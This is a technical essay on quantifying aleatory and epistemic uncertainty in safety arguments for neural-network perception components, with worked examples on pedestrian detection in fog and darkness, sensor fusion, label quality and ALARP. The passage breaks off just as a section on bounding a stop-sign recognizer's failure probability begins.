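# Aleatory uncertainty in the safety assessment of neural-network components: how to reduce it, carry it to system level and count it in a safety argument

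## What aleatory uncertainty is and how a safety assessment counts it

Aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains when one knows the chosen inputs and has the best model those inputs allow. Machine-learning authors mostly call it "aleatoric" uncertainty. It matters to safety engineers because neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, now interpret camera images in cars, trains and aircraft, and an image does not always contain the information the network needs. Fog, glare or an object in the way may have hidden it. Anyone arguing that such a system is safe has to estimate how often this happens and how often it leads to harm.

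Take one frame from a camera on the front of a train, at dusk, with rain on the lens. Beside the track is a dark vertical smear. Two experienced labellers, the people who mark up images for a network to learn from, look at it. One marks a person, the other a signal post. (The train, and every number attached to it below, is the author's own illustration.)

The object beside the track either was a person or was not, but the frame may not show which. Suppose that 30% of all frames that look exactly like this one show a person. Then 0.3 is the best probability anyone can give from the frame alone, and further training will not improve on it. The uncertainty that remains is aleatory. If the network instead gives 0.1 because it has seen few frames taken at dusk, the gap between 0.1 and 0.3 reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced by more data, tests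 or analysis.

Disagreement between labellers only hints at whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic, since one of them may be bad at the job. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), suggested asking labellers to draw an interval around the edges of each object instead of a single box. They thought these intervals could be used to check estimates of aleatory uncertainty, but not of epistemic uncertainty.

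The smear could also be a cow, which the labelling scheme does not include. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), call this ontological uncertainty, meaning that the model omits something relevant. In their example, the developers of a camera system expect only cars and pedestrians. The next object has a probability of 0.6 of being a car, 0.3 of being a pedestrian and 0.1 of being something unknown. That spread of objects is the aleatory part, and doubt about how well the system classifies cars and pedestrians is epistemic. The "unknown" entry stands for the ontological part, and its value of 0.1 is a placeholder because nobody can measure the frequency of things they have not thought of. More observation of the existing classes improves the estimates for those classes, but a missing class requires someone to study the environment again and extend the model.

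### Bayes error

The best possible guess for any input is its most probable class. If P(y | x) is the probability of class y given input x, this guess is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). The average of this probability over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on those inputs, however large its network or training set. On the smeared frame, the best guess is "post", and it is wrong 30% of the time. If 2% of all frames are like that and the rest are perfectly clear, the Bayes error is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006.

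A different input can reduce aleatory uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when a classifier sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees two. For the train, the second feature might come from a thermal camera. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also warn that the richer input makes the model harder to fit, so aleatory uncertainty falls while epistemic uncertainty rises, and the engineers need more data.

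Bayes error is also the wrong lower bound for a safety assessment, because it counts all mistakes equally. A network that labels every smeared frame "person" is wrong on 70% of them but never misses anyone. Its designers have accepted needless braking in exchange for fewer false negatives (objects that are present but that the network does not report). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, which takes the severity of each mistake into account. Suppose a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed person has a loss of 100. When the probability of a person is 0.3, the expected loss is 30 for driving on and 0.7 for braking. Braking has the lower expected loss whenever that probability exceeds 1/101.

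### The dispute over the division

If a second sensor such as the thermal camera would have resolved the smear, the uncertainty may not have been irreducible. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, argued that the division depends on the model and on the person who builds it. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the common example of a coin toss, which counts as random until someone knows the full physical state of the coin, when the uncertainty becomes epistemic. Likewise, an engineer who is still choosing sensors for the train should call the uncertainty from the smear epistemic, but it becomes aleatory once the camera is installed and the budget is spent.

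This seems right, but it only means that an assessment has to state its inputs before it calls any uncertainty irreducible.

Machine-learning researchers have gone further in their objections since 2024. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are each used for too many different things. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, and an estimate of that remaining uncertainty made from limited data. These can all differ, and the estimate can be far from the true value.

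ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) gives a simple example of the confusion. When a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains even with infinite data. Some authors call this error aleatory for that reason, while others call it epistemic because a more flexible model would remove it. Treating it as epistemic is the useful choice for safety, since engineers can fix a poor choice of model and should not be able to attribute it to chance.

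Experiments also suggest that a popular formula for separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty hardly separates them. The formula splits a network's total uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its plausible versions (labelled aleatory) and the disagreement between them (labelled epistemic). According to the ICLR Blogposts article, Mucsányi and colleagues computed both parts with twelve methods, and the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

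The most recent objection is a proof by Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, that uses a world with two regions. All training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, the label is fixed by a hidden bit, 0 or 1, about which the training data contain no information. A model's prediction for region 1 therefore stays at 50:50 however many samples it gets from region 0, while a single sample from region 1 reveals the bit. The standard measure classes all of the uncertainty about region 1 as epistemic. Under the standard definition, none of it is epistemic, because epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data. The measure and the definition cannot both be right, so Young splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from somewhere else removes.

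Young also treats the case where a small fraction η of the training data does come from region 1. The number of samples needed then grows as 1/η. If one frame in 100,000 shows freezing fog, for example, a random collection of 10,000 frames has a 90% chance of containing none. A train operator would therefore gain more from sending a camera out in freezing fog than from another year of ordinary recording.

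Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble (several networks trained separately on the same task) can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Given this and the correlations, it is unwise for a safety argument to rely on separate aleatory and epistemic uncertainties read off a network's output. A safety assessment can instead count failures on a representative sample, and apply the distinction to the failures. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction this way for BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. It treats the event that a sensor misses a pedestrian as aleatory, and the probability of that event as epistemic.

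### How a deterministic program gets a failure probability

A trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic. The same image always produces the same output, so it is not obvious what a probability of failure could refer to.

It refers to the images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center on a warning system for taxiing aircraft, adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the network is wrong:

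p = Σ P(x) · 1[f(x) is wrong]

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and the bracket equals 1 if that output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probabilities P(x) make up the operational profile: how often each kind of input or situation occurs in real operation. (The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend, and the authorities permit, the system to operate. A list of permitted conditions is not yet a profile, because it lacks the frequencies.)

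Two changes fit Pai's formula to the train. It counts every wrong answer, whereas a failure probability for safety purposes should count only the unsafe ones. And it assumes that each image has one correct answer. The smeared frame has two, depending on what was beside the track, so the bracket has to become a probability:

p = Σ P(x) · P(f(x) is unsafe | x)

For the smeared frame, the second factor is 0.3 if the network outputs "post" and 0 if it outputs "person". Aleatory uncertainty enters the calculation through this factor and needs no separate term.

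The failure probability p therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose the network fails on 10% of foggy frames and 0.01% of clear ones. If 1% of frames are foggy, p is about 0.0011. If the train moves to a valley where 5% of frames are foggy, p rises to about 0.0051, even though the software is unchanged.

Conventional software also receives inputs from an unpredictable world, so the same sum would work for it, but engineers choose not to use it. Pai explains that the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require a more rigorous development process when the consequences of a failure would be more severe. Aravantinos and Schlicht reason that hardware fails at random, so engineers can run it for a long time and count the failures, whereas a software failure is systematic and recurs whenever the same input and internal state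 recur. Once a bug has been found it should be fixed, so there is little point in publishing a failure rate for it.

That reasoning does not hold for a neural network. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that shifting a pedestrian slightly in an image can change the output, and that no engineer can follow the logic well enough to predict when. They compare this to hardware, whose failures look random only because nobody can track every atom. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unsuitable for perception, where some infrequent failures always remain. The objection is stronger for aleatory uncertainty, because there is no bug to fix when a scene with a person and a scene without one produce the same image. Pai expects aircraft rules to require numerical targets for learned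 components in addition to the usual process rigour.

### From failure probability to hazard rate

Safety targets for whole systems usually come per hour of operation, so the failure probability needs converting. Call each occasion on which the system must respond correctly a demand. Then

hazard rate = demand rate × failure probability × probability that nothing else in the system catches the error.

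The hazard rate is the expected number of dangerous system failures per hour of operation. If the train meets a person near the track once every 10 hours on average, the detector misses 0.2% of these people, and a second safeguard fails to catch 5% of the misses, the hazard rate is 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.00001 per hour, or one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

The assessor compares this with the safety target, the highest failure probability or hazard rate that the assessment accepts. The target is called a tolerable hazard rate in railways and a quantitative safety objective in aviation. It gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. Pai cites an allowable probability of 0.001 per flight hour for a failure classed as minor in aviation, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload. The assessor can also work backwards from the target to the highest miss rate allowed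 for the detector. If the train's target were one dangerous failure in a million hours, the detector could miss at most 2 in every 10,000 people it encounters.

The last factor in the product needs the most scrutiny, because it must be the chance that the second safeguard fails *given that the detector has already failed*. If the safeguard is another camera, fog that makes the detector fail will often make the safeguard fail too. This is a common-cause failure, and a 5% failure rate measured in good weather would then be much too low.

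### Why a known 0.002 differs from a believed 0.002

Suppose the operator can buy one of two detectors. Engineers know that detector A's failure probability is exactly 0.002. They know only that detector B's failure probability is either 0.001 or 0.003, and they think the two values are equally likely. Assume that each detector's failures on different demands are independent, given its failure probability.

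| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on one demand | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Chance that two given demands both fail | 0.000004 | 0.000005 |
| Chance of 1,000 demands without failure | 0.135 | 0.209 |
| Failures in a million demands | about 2,000 | about 1,000 or about 3,000 |

On a single demand, A and B are equally likely to fail. Over 1,000 demands, the probability that A has no failures is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. For B, it is the average of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 0.368) and 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 0.050), or about 0.209. So B is more likely to pass a 1,000-demand acceptance test, even though the expected number of failures is two for both.

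The difference arises because B's demands all depend on the same unknown value. A failure on one demand is evidence that the true value is 0.003, which makes failure on the next more likely. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned that epistemic uncertainty can introduce this kind of dependence among random events, and that an analyst who mislabels the uncertainty may overlook it.

The bottom row shows why the two kinds of uncertainty belong in different parts of a safety argument. A's failures are individually unpredictable, but over a million demands they total 2,000, give or take about 45, so aleatory uncertainty can be included in a failure rate. The uncertainty about B does not average out over more journeys, because the whole fleet shares the same value, either the good one that gives 1,000 failures or the bad one that gives 3,000.

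Suppose the safety target is a failure probability of at most 0.0025. A meets it, but B has only a 50% probability of meeting it, so the assessment of B also needs a statement of confidence. After 1,000 demands without failure, Bayes' rule raises the probability that B is the good version from 50% to 88% and lowers its expected failure probability from 0.002 to about 0.0012. The same test on A changes nothing, because A's failure probability is already known. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) gives the general rule that more data may improve the estimate of a distribution, while the variability itself remains.

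A real detector's failure probability is not limited to two candidate values, so assessors generally use an upper confidence bound. This is a value computed from test results that the true failure probability exceeds only with a stated small probability, often 5%. The bound can replace the unknown true value in the hazard-rate calculation, and the resulting rate then has the same stated confidence. The stop-sign case shows how to calculate the bound from test counts.

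Experts disagree about how much it matters to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Werling and colleagues say that doing so is helpful but not crucial, because probability theory can carry both through to a single risk estimate. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, insist on modelling them separately and warn that blending them can bias the analysis and mislead its readers. Judging by the two detectors, each side seems right about a different question. Averaging is enough to estimate the expected harm on the next demand, but not to support the claim that a fleet meets its target. The average for B is 0.002, below the target of 0.0025, yet B has a one-half chance of missing the target.

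Neither calculation helps if the test images don't represent the conditions in which the component will operate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) discusses this problem as assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the evidence and reasoning in an assurance case are valid. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety claims. The paper uses a scale from the economist Sheila Dow that runs from randomness, which a variance can describe, through degrees of belief, where confidence intervals apply, and doubt about whether the evidence is complete, to ignorance of how the system works at all. An upper confidence bound deals with the second level, so a bound from 100,000 summer frames applies only to summer, however tight it is.

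### Two kinds of safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between what engineers have shown or expect and the limit at which the system becomes unsafe. A safety assessment expresses it in two ways.

A margin in probability is the gap between a failure probability or hazard rate and its target. If the upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 0.002 and the target is 0.0025, the margin is 0.0005, or a factor of 1.25. Testing can widen the margin without any change to the product, because a longer test with few failures lowers the bound towards the true probability. More testing cannot reliably lower the bound below the true probability, which includes the aleatory failures.

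A margin in physical units is a distance, a force or a time. For the train, it might be the distance in metres between the front buffer and the person when the train has stopped. Li and colleagues give the textbook example from structural engineering, where the margin is strength minus load. With a mean strength of 50, a mean load of 20 and standard deviations of 10 and 4 respectively, the average margin is 30 units. Both quantities vary, so the load sometimes exceeds the strength. If they are independent and normally distributed, this happens with probability Φ(−30/√(10² + 4²)), about 0.0027, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

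A physical margin means little until someone states the spread, because the spread is needed to convert the margin into a failure probability. If the standard deviation of the strength rises from 10 to 12, the average margin is still 30, but the failure probability more than triples, to about 0.009 (the author's own arithmetic). Nuclear engineers have also linked margins to probabilities. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), a conference paper on keeping ageing US reactors in service, contrasts conventional deterministic margins with probabilistic ones.

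Because aleatory uncertainty can be counted in two ways, it is easy to count it twice. If the test frames contained fog as often as the train will meet it, the failure count already includes the people missed in fog. An assessor who then adds an allowance "for aleatory uncertainty" to the failure probability counts the same fog again, and may reject a detector that meets its target. An allowance is justified when the test left something out, for example when the frames had less fog than the route does, or when the count recorded whether the detector saw the person but not how far off its distance estimate was.

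## Pedestrians in fog and darkness: reducing the uncertainty at its source

Engineers can try to reduce the number of people a detector misses in fog before they count the misses that remain. Pedestrian detection is a good case study because fog and darkness remove information from a camera image in fairly simple ways. In the dark, little light reaches the camera, and random noise hides the difference between a person and the background. In fog, water droplets scatter the light, so the person fades towards the same grey as everything else. Detection in the dark is also important because about 75% of deaths among vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, happen in darkness, according to an estimate cited in *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues, 2026).

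Engineers can add another kind of sensor, capture more light or detail with the camera, correct the training labels, give the network an easier task, or stop operating in the worst conditions. Only new sensors and better images add information to the input. The other measures can still prevent accidents, but they address different causes.

### Another kind of sensor

An ordinary camera depends on light from lamps and the sky. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so it works in the dark, but fog droplets also reflect the pulses. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog. A thermal camera records the heat a body gives off. A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which keeps out most of the glare from nearer fog.

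*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates radar "very good" both at night and in bad weather, and lidar "very good" at night but "poor" in bad weather. It also rates lidar as taking the most effort to install. These ratings overstate how well radar works for pedestrians. In a field comparison at a junction in Colorado Springs, described in *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), radar detected vehicles 400 m away but misclassified vulnerable road users because they reflect so little of the signal. Radar also returns few points per object, as *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) notes, so a network has little shape to recognise.

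A fair test of a sensor keeps the network and the scenes the same and changes only the inputs. Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *SAMFusion*, with a network that combines up to four sensors. They used SeeingThroughFog, a set of 12,997 labelled scenes from northern Europe, and tested on 1,046 daytime and 895 night-time scenes. The results below are for pedestrians 50 to 80 m away.

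| Sensors | Average precision, day | Average precision, night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar | 28.55 | 20.80 |
| Camera, gated camera, lidar | 28.94 | 22.34 |
| Camera, lidar, radar | 35.02 | 20.95 |
| Gated camera, lidar, radar | 32.17 | 24.40 |
| All four | 35.60 | 26.85 |

Average precision is a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector reports). It is not a detection rate, so the score of 26.85 cannot be used in a hazard-rate formula.

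Adding radar to the camera and lidar raised the daytime score by 6.5 points but the night-time score by only 0.15, too small a gain to be meaningful on 895 scenes. When the gated camera was also present, radar added 4.5 points at night. This may be because radar can detect an object, but the network needs a usable image to recognise it as a person.

In fog, at the same distance, the four-sensor network scored 34.31 and the best camera-and-lidar competitor 17.05. Within 30 m the scores were much closer, at 83.18 and 79.25. The two networks also differed in design, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the extra sensors alone.

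*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) gives detection rates, though for obstacles in general. Radar proposes an obstacle and the camera confirms or rejects it. In the evening the system confirmed every real obstacle (100% recall), but only 27% of its confirmations were correct, against about 77% by day. Street lamps and reflective surfaces caused many of the false confirmations. The evening sample had 92 cases, and these percentages imply that at most 24 of them contained a real obstacle (this report's calculation). That is too few to be strong evidence that the system rarely misses an obstacle. Braking on these confirmations would also be unsafe, because about three quarters of them were false.

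Thermal cameras also have practical drawbacks. Window glass blocks the heat radiation they record, so Bouzoulas and colleagues had to mount theirs on the roof of the car, beside an ordinary camera. The two cameras' images lined up best at 20 m and less well at other distances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* that thermal contrast collapses when a person wears heavy clothing or stands in front of a warm surface. Infrared datasets are also smaller than datasets of ordinary photographs, so a network that relies on them may start with more epistemic uncertainty.

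No sensor can remove the uncertainty about what a pedestrian will do next. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes this uncertainty in the environment from uncertainty in observations, which comes from sensor limits such as noise, resolution and field of view.

### How much a second sensor can gain

A small model shows what to expect from a second sensor. (The model and its numbers are the author's own.) Suppose a sensor turns each scene into a single number. When nobody is there, the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a person is there, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is still 1. Both situations are equally common. The best rule is to report a person whenever the number exceeds 1, and it is wrong with probability

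Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9%.

This is the Bayes error for that sensor.

We can add a second sensor of equal quality, with noise independent of the first sensor's, and average the two numbers. The means stay at 0 and 2, but the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This reduces the error to Φ(−√2), about 7.9%.

The noise in real sensors is rarely independent, since the same fog weakens both the camera image and the lidar return. If the correlation between the two noises is ρ, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 + ρ)/2). With ρ = 0.5 this is about 0.87, and the error is Φ(−1.155), about 12.4%. The second sensor then reduces the error by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 8.0 if the noises were independent.

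Adding more sensors of this kind soon brings little benefit. With n sensors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which approaches ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.5, the error therefore never falls below 7.9%, the error of two independent sensors. If the budget allows one more sensor, it should be one that fails for a different physical reason, even if it performs slightly worse on a clear day.

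The engineer can also reduce misses without buying anything. Lowering the single sensor's threshold for reporting a person to 0.5 cuts misses from 15.9% to 6.7% but raises false alarms from 15.9% to 30.9%. The emergency-braking system had a similar trade-off in the evening. A comparison of detection rates therefore means little without the false-alarm rates.

### Resolution and exposure

Light arrives in packets, photons, and their number varies at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average has a random error of about √N, so a pixel with 100 photons has an error of 10% and one with 400 has an error of 5%. Quadrupling the exposure time halves the relative noise. The price is blur. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 20 m away who crosses at 1.5 m/s moves 0.75 pixels during an exposure of 10 milliseconds and 3 pixels during one of 40 milliseconds. (The numbers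 in this paragraph and the next two are illustrations by the author.)

Higher resolution helps when a person covers too few pixels to have a recognisable shape. In the same camera, someone 1.7 m tall and 60 m away is 28 pixels high. Doubling the resolution in each direction makes that 57 pixels, but the network has to process four times as many pixels. If the chip stays the same size, each pixel also receives a quarter of the light and has twice the relative noise. By day, the extra detail is usually worth the added noise. At night, when light is already scarce, doubling the resolution mostly spreads the same light over more pixels.

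Both measures are less effective in fog, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. When visibility is 60 m, a person at 30 m keeps √0.05, or 22%, of the contrast, and a person at 60 m keeps 5%. A longer exposure reduces the noise but also collects more scattered light, so the contrast at 60 m stays at 5%.

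The little direct evidence on resolution is not encouraging. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) simulated a lidar that adapts to where the driver is looking. Without fog, it detected an approaching vehicle about 5.8 seconds before arrival, and in moderate fog the standard lidar did so about 4.5 seconds before. Controlling the lidar's range restored the warning time to about its fog-free value, but controlling its resolution gave no benefit. These results come from simulation, and the target was a vehicle, which is larger than a pedestrian.

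### Labels from several annotators

Suppose labellers leave out 30% of the distant pedestrians in a training set, even though the pedestrians are clearly visible. A network trained on the set will learn that an object that looks exactly like a distant pedestrian has a 0.7 probability of being one. The remaining 0.3 comes from careless labelling, and better labels would remove it. It can look like aleatory uncertainty because more data labelled the same way will not reduce it.

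Omissions on this scale do occur. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used collection of German street scenes from 2012. Between 18% and 49% of pedestrians originally had no label or a badly placed one, depending on whether the count included tiny figures, doubtful ones and regions that the original labellers had deliberately skipped. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to all object classes and three more datasets. It estimates that KITTI's original labels miss 41.5% of all visible objects and the group's new labels miss 11.6%. For Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, the figures are 11.1% and 3.8%.

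Pedestrians may not be the class most affected by labelling errors. When *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) relabelled 97 KITTI images, 425 of the 430 added boxes were for cars. Labelling errors also occur in datasets recorded partly at night. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) describes the original labels of KAIST, a standard dataset of paired thermal and ordinary images, as noisy.

With several annotators, a label can also record doubt. If 7 of 11 people say that a shape is a person, the label becomes 0.64 instead of "yes". This soft label keeps ambiguity that a hard label would hide. So far, soft labels have mainly been used for measurement. In preliminary experiments by Penquitt and colleagues in 2026, training on them improved calibration (the agreement between a network's predicted uncertainty and its actual errors) only slightly. Their soft labels also covered only uncertainty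 about what an object is, not where it is.

Good labels take time. In the 2025 study, drawing one box took an average of 44 seconds, and asking 11 people "Is this a pedestrian?" took another 38. The full procedure, with about 48 answers per object, took around 229 seconds for drawing and checking together. The cheap version was a false economy, because it introduced several hundred new errors and low-quality relabelling did more harm than good. (Errors in test labels also distort any bound on the failure probability, as the stop-sign case will show.)

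At night, extra annotators don't help if none of them can see the person. The people who labelled LLVIP, a night-time dataset from 2021, worked from thermal images for this reason. Bouzoulas and colleagues automated the labelling. They drove around Espoo and Helsinki for 60 hours with a thermal camera and an ordinary camera running, used one network to find people in the thermal images, and copied its boxes onto the ordinary images. Then they trained a second network on the ordinary images alone.

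The test used about 1,400 night-time images containing 1,173 pedestrians. An off-the-shelf detector found 15.4% of them. Further training on 441 hand-labelled images raised this to 16.2%, but with many more false alarms. Training on 51,483 images with thermal labels raised it to 20.8%, with about the same precision as the off-the-shelf detector. The final detector receives no thermal images, so the labels added no information to its input, and all of the improvement came from lower epistemic uncertainty. The thermal camera is needed only on the car that records the training data. A detection rate of 20.8% is still very low, partly because many of the pedestrians were far away.

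### Easier questions and excluded conditions

In the dark, a network may be unable to tell a pedestrian from a cyclist but still detect a human. Suppose, in another invented example, that the best probabilities for a shape are 0.4 for a pedestrian, 0.3 for a cyclist and 0.3 for a post. The best guess among the three classes is wrong 60% of the time. If the network only has to classify the shape as "human" or "not human" from the same image, the best guess is wrong 30% of the time, because the uncertainty between pedestrian and cyclist no longer matters.

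The same applies to position. Palladin and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found when the predicted and true boxes overlapped by as little as 10% of their combined volume. Bouzoulas and colleagues found that thermal labels generally improved detection but made the boxes less exact in nearly every version. They accepted this because detecting a person matters more than outlining one precisely. That is right for emergency braking, but a car that steers around the person needs accurate edges and must distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, who move differently. A system with coarser outputs has to leave more room and stop more often.

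Penquitt and colleagues applied a similar idea to human annotators in 2025, replacing the question "Is this a pedestrian?" with two simpler ones, whether it is a human and what it is doing. The average width of the confidence interval around a soft label fell from 0.41 to 0.29. However, asking two questions also doubled the number of answers from 11 to 22, and doubling a sample typically narrows an interval by a factor of √2, which is enough to explain the whole drop. The narrower intervals are therefore not evidence that the simpler questions are clearer, though they may well be.

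The last resort is to remove fog from the operational design domain. Gansch and Adee, however, class this as uncertainty prevention, which they recommend before other measures because it eliminates the need for them. The first section's network failed on 10% of foggy frames, and 1% of all frames had fog. Excluding those frames would cut the failure probability from about 0.0011 to 0.0001, a reduction of about 90%.

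That calculation assumes that the train's fog monitor detects all fog. If the monitor misses one foggy frame in ten, the failure probability is about 0.0002, double the value with perfect detection. The monitor will also stop some trains in clear weather, and a train needs a safe way to finish or interrupt its journey when it meets fog between stations. Darkness is much harder to exclude, because a car that didn't brake for pedestrians at night would leave them unprotected during the hours when most pedestrian deaths occur.

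### Telling whether an error is aleatory

Before buying a new sensor, engineers need to know whether the existing one has reached its limit. They can look for three signs, though each can be misleading.

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training data. If it flattens, the remaining error may be aleatory for that sensor. Bouzoulas and colleagues trained detectors on sets of different sizes, which gives a rough curve. One of their networks, RF-DETR, had an average precision (here on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.161 with 6,164 images, 0.225 with 27,930 and 0.224 with 54,854. Its curve flattened because of limits in the network and its training, while the images still contained information it hadn't used. The other network, YOLO, scored 0.282 with 51,483 of the same images, and RF-DETR scored 0.219 on that set.

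The larger of these sets also included smaller pedestrians, so the sets differed in more than size. Even a curve from sets that differ only in size can mislead if every new image comes from the same conditions, as in Young's example with two regions. A detector trained on clear nights can stop improving as more clear-night images are added, even though images from one night of fog would improve it.

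Disagreement between competent annotators who see the same image is more direct evidence that the image is ambiguous. To check this, Penquitt and colleagues asked experts in 2025 to judge whether objects were pedestrians, with the options "clearly", "maybe" and "no". The crowd's average probability that a "maybe" object was a pedestrian was 0.48, close to the ideal 0.5. People also tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure. In the 2026 study, naming a class in the question raised that class's probability by an average of 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, but had no such effect in KITTI.

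If a pedestrian is invisible in a dark image, eleven annotators will all say that the road is empty, and the soft label will show complete certainty. *Bridging the RGB-IR Gap* (2026) gives night-time examples from LLVIP in which people are hard to find in the ordinary image but obvious in the infrared one. Disagreement between annotators therefore detects partial loss of information better than total loss, which is more dangerous. A network also isn't limited to what people can see, since it may find a pattern in dark pixels that look uniformly black on a screen.

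The most convincing sign that an error is aleatory for a given sensor is that adding a new sensor lowers it after more data has failed to. This shows that the missing information existed but the old sensor had not captured it. But a new sensor usually comes with a new network design, which may be what lowered the error. Palladin and colleagues kept all four sensors connected and changed only how the network combined them. The daytime score for distant pedestrians rose from 28.94 to 40.16, so a good part of the earlier error was not aleatory for those sensors.

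Zhang and colleagues gave an infrared detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings, and it performed better than with a grey-scale imitation of that difference. As a control, they fed random numbers into the same part of the network, and detection improved further. The random numbers contained no information about people, so they must have helped the network in some other way. More researchers should run this control, because an engineer who compared only detection with and without temperature could credit the sensor with the whole gain.

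The three signs work best together, applied to the particular images where the detector fails. If the detector still fails on the same foggy scenes after varied new data, better labels and a different network have been tried, but succeeds with a gated camera, the error was very probably aleatory for the old camera. If the gated camera makes no difference, it remains unclear whether the error was aleatory, because the network may have had too few gated images to learn from.

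### How far to go

Engineers can nearly always add another sensor, so they need a rule for when to stop. A common one is ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". It applies between an upper limit, above which the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a lower limit, below which no further reduction is required. Between these limits, the developer has to adopt every measure whose safety gain justifies its cost.

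In another of the author's own examples, a fleet of 100 trains runs 5,000 hours a year per train, with a hazard rate of 0.8 dangerous failures per million hours. That meets the target of one per million hours but still means 8 expected dangerous failures over 20 years. Fitting every train with a thermal camera would cost €2 million in total and prevent 4 of them, at €500,000 per failure prevented. Most people would call that reasonable, and ALARP then requires the cameras even though the fleet already meets the target. A second set of thermal cameras would be blinded by the same warm backgrounds as the first and might prevent only another 0.5 failures, at €4 million per failure prevented, so the operator could make a fair case for declining it.

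ALARP is not enough by itself, because the lowest risk that is reasonably achievable may still be too high. The Finnish detector found 20.8% of pedestrians at night. If that were the best result achievable with an ordinary camera at reasonable cost, the detector would satisfy ALARP but be inadequate as a car's only protection for pedestrians. Engineers therefore also need a numerical safety target that would rule it out. They can derive the target by comparison with human drivers, an existing technical system, or the general death rate of the population.

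A target alone has the opposite weakness, because it lets a developer ignore cheap improvements once the target is met. Machine learning often produces such improvements, and ALARP requires developers to adopt them as they become available. ALARP also applies to decisions that have no numerical target. For example, nobody knows how many annotators per object are enough for safety, but a team can keep adding them until improving the labels further would cost more than is reasonable.

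When both criteria apply, the stricter one determines how much to spend. Comparisons between sensors, labels and networks during development support the ALARP claim, but showing that the target is met requires a representative test sample that played no part in those choices, together with a statement of confidence. Bouzoulas and colleagues compared their label filters on the same night-time images that they used for the final scores. This is enough to show that thermal labels help, but the best of many versions probably scored well on those images partly by chance, so a safety assessor should expect it to do slightly worse on new ones.

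## Stop-sign recognition: bounding the failure probability of one component

To show that a component meets a numerical target, engineers count its failures on a representative test and need a rule for how many failures to allow. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works out such a rule for a network that decides whether a camera image shows a stop sign. The paper's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real detector.

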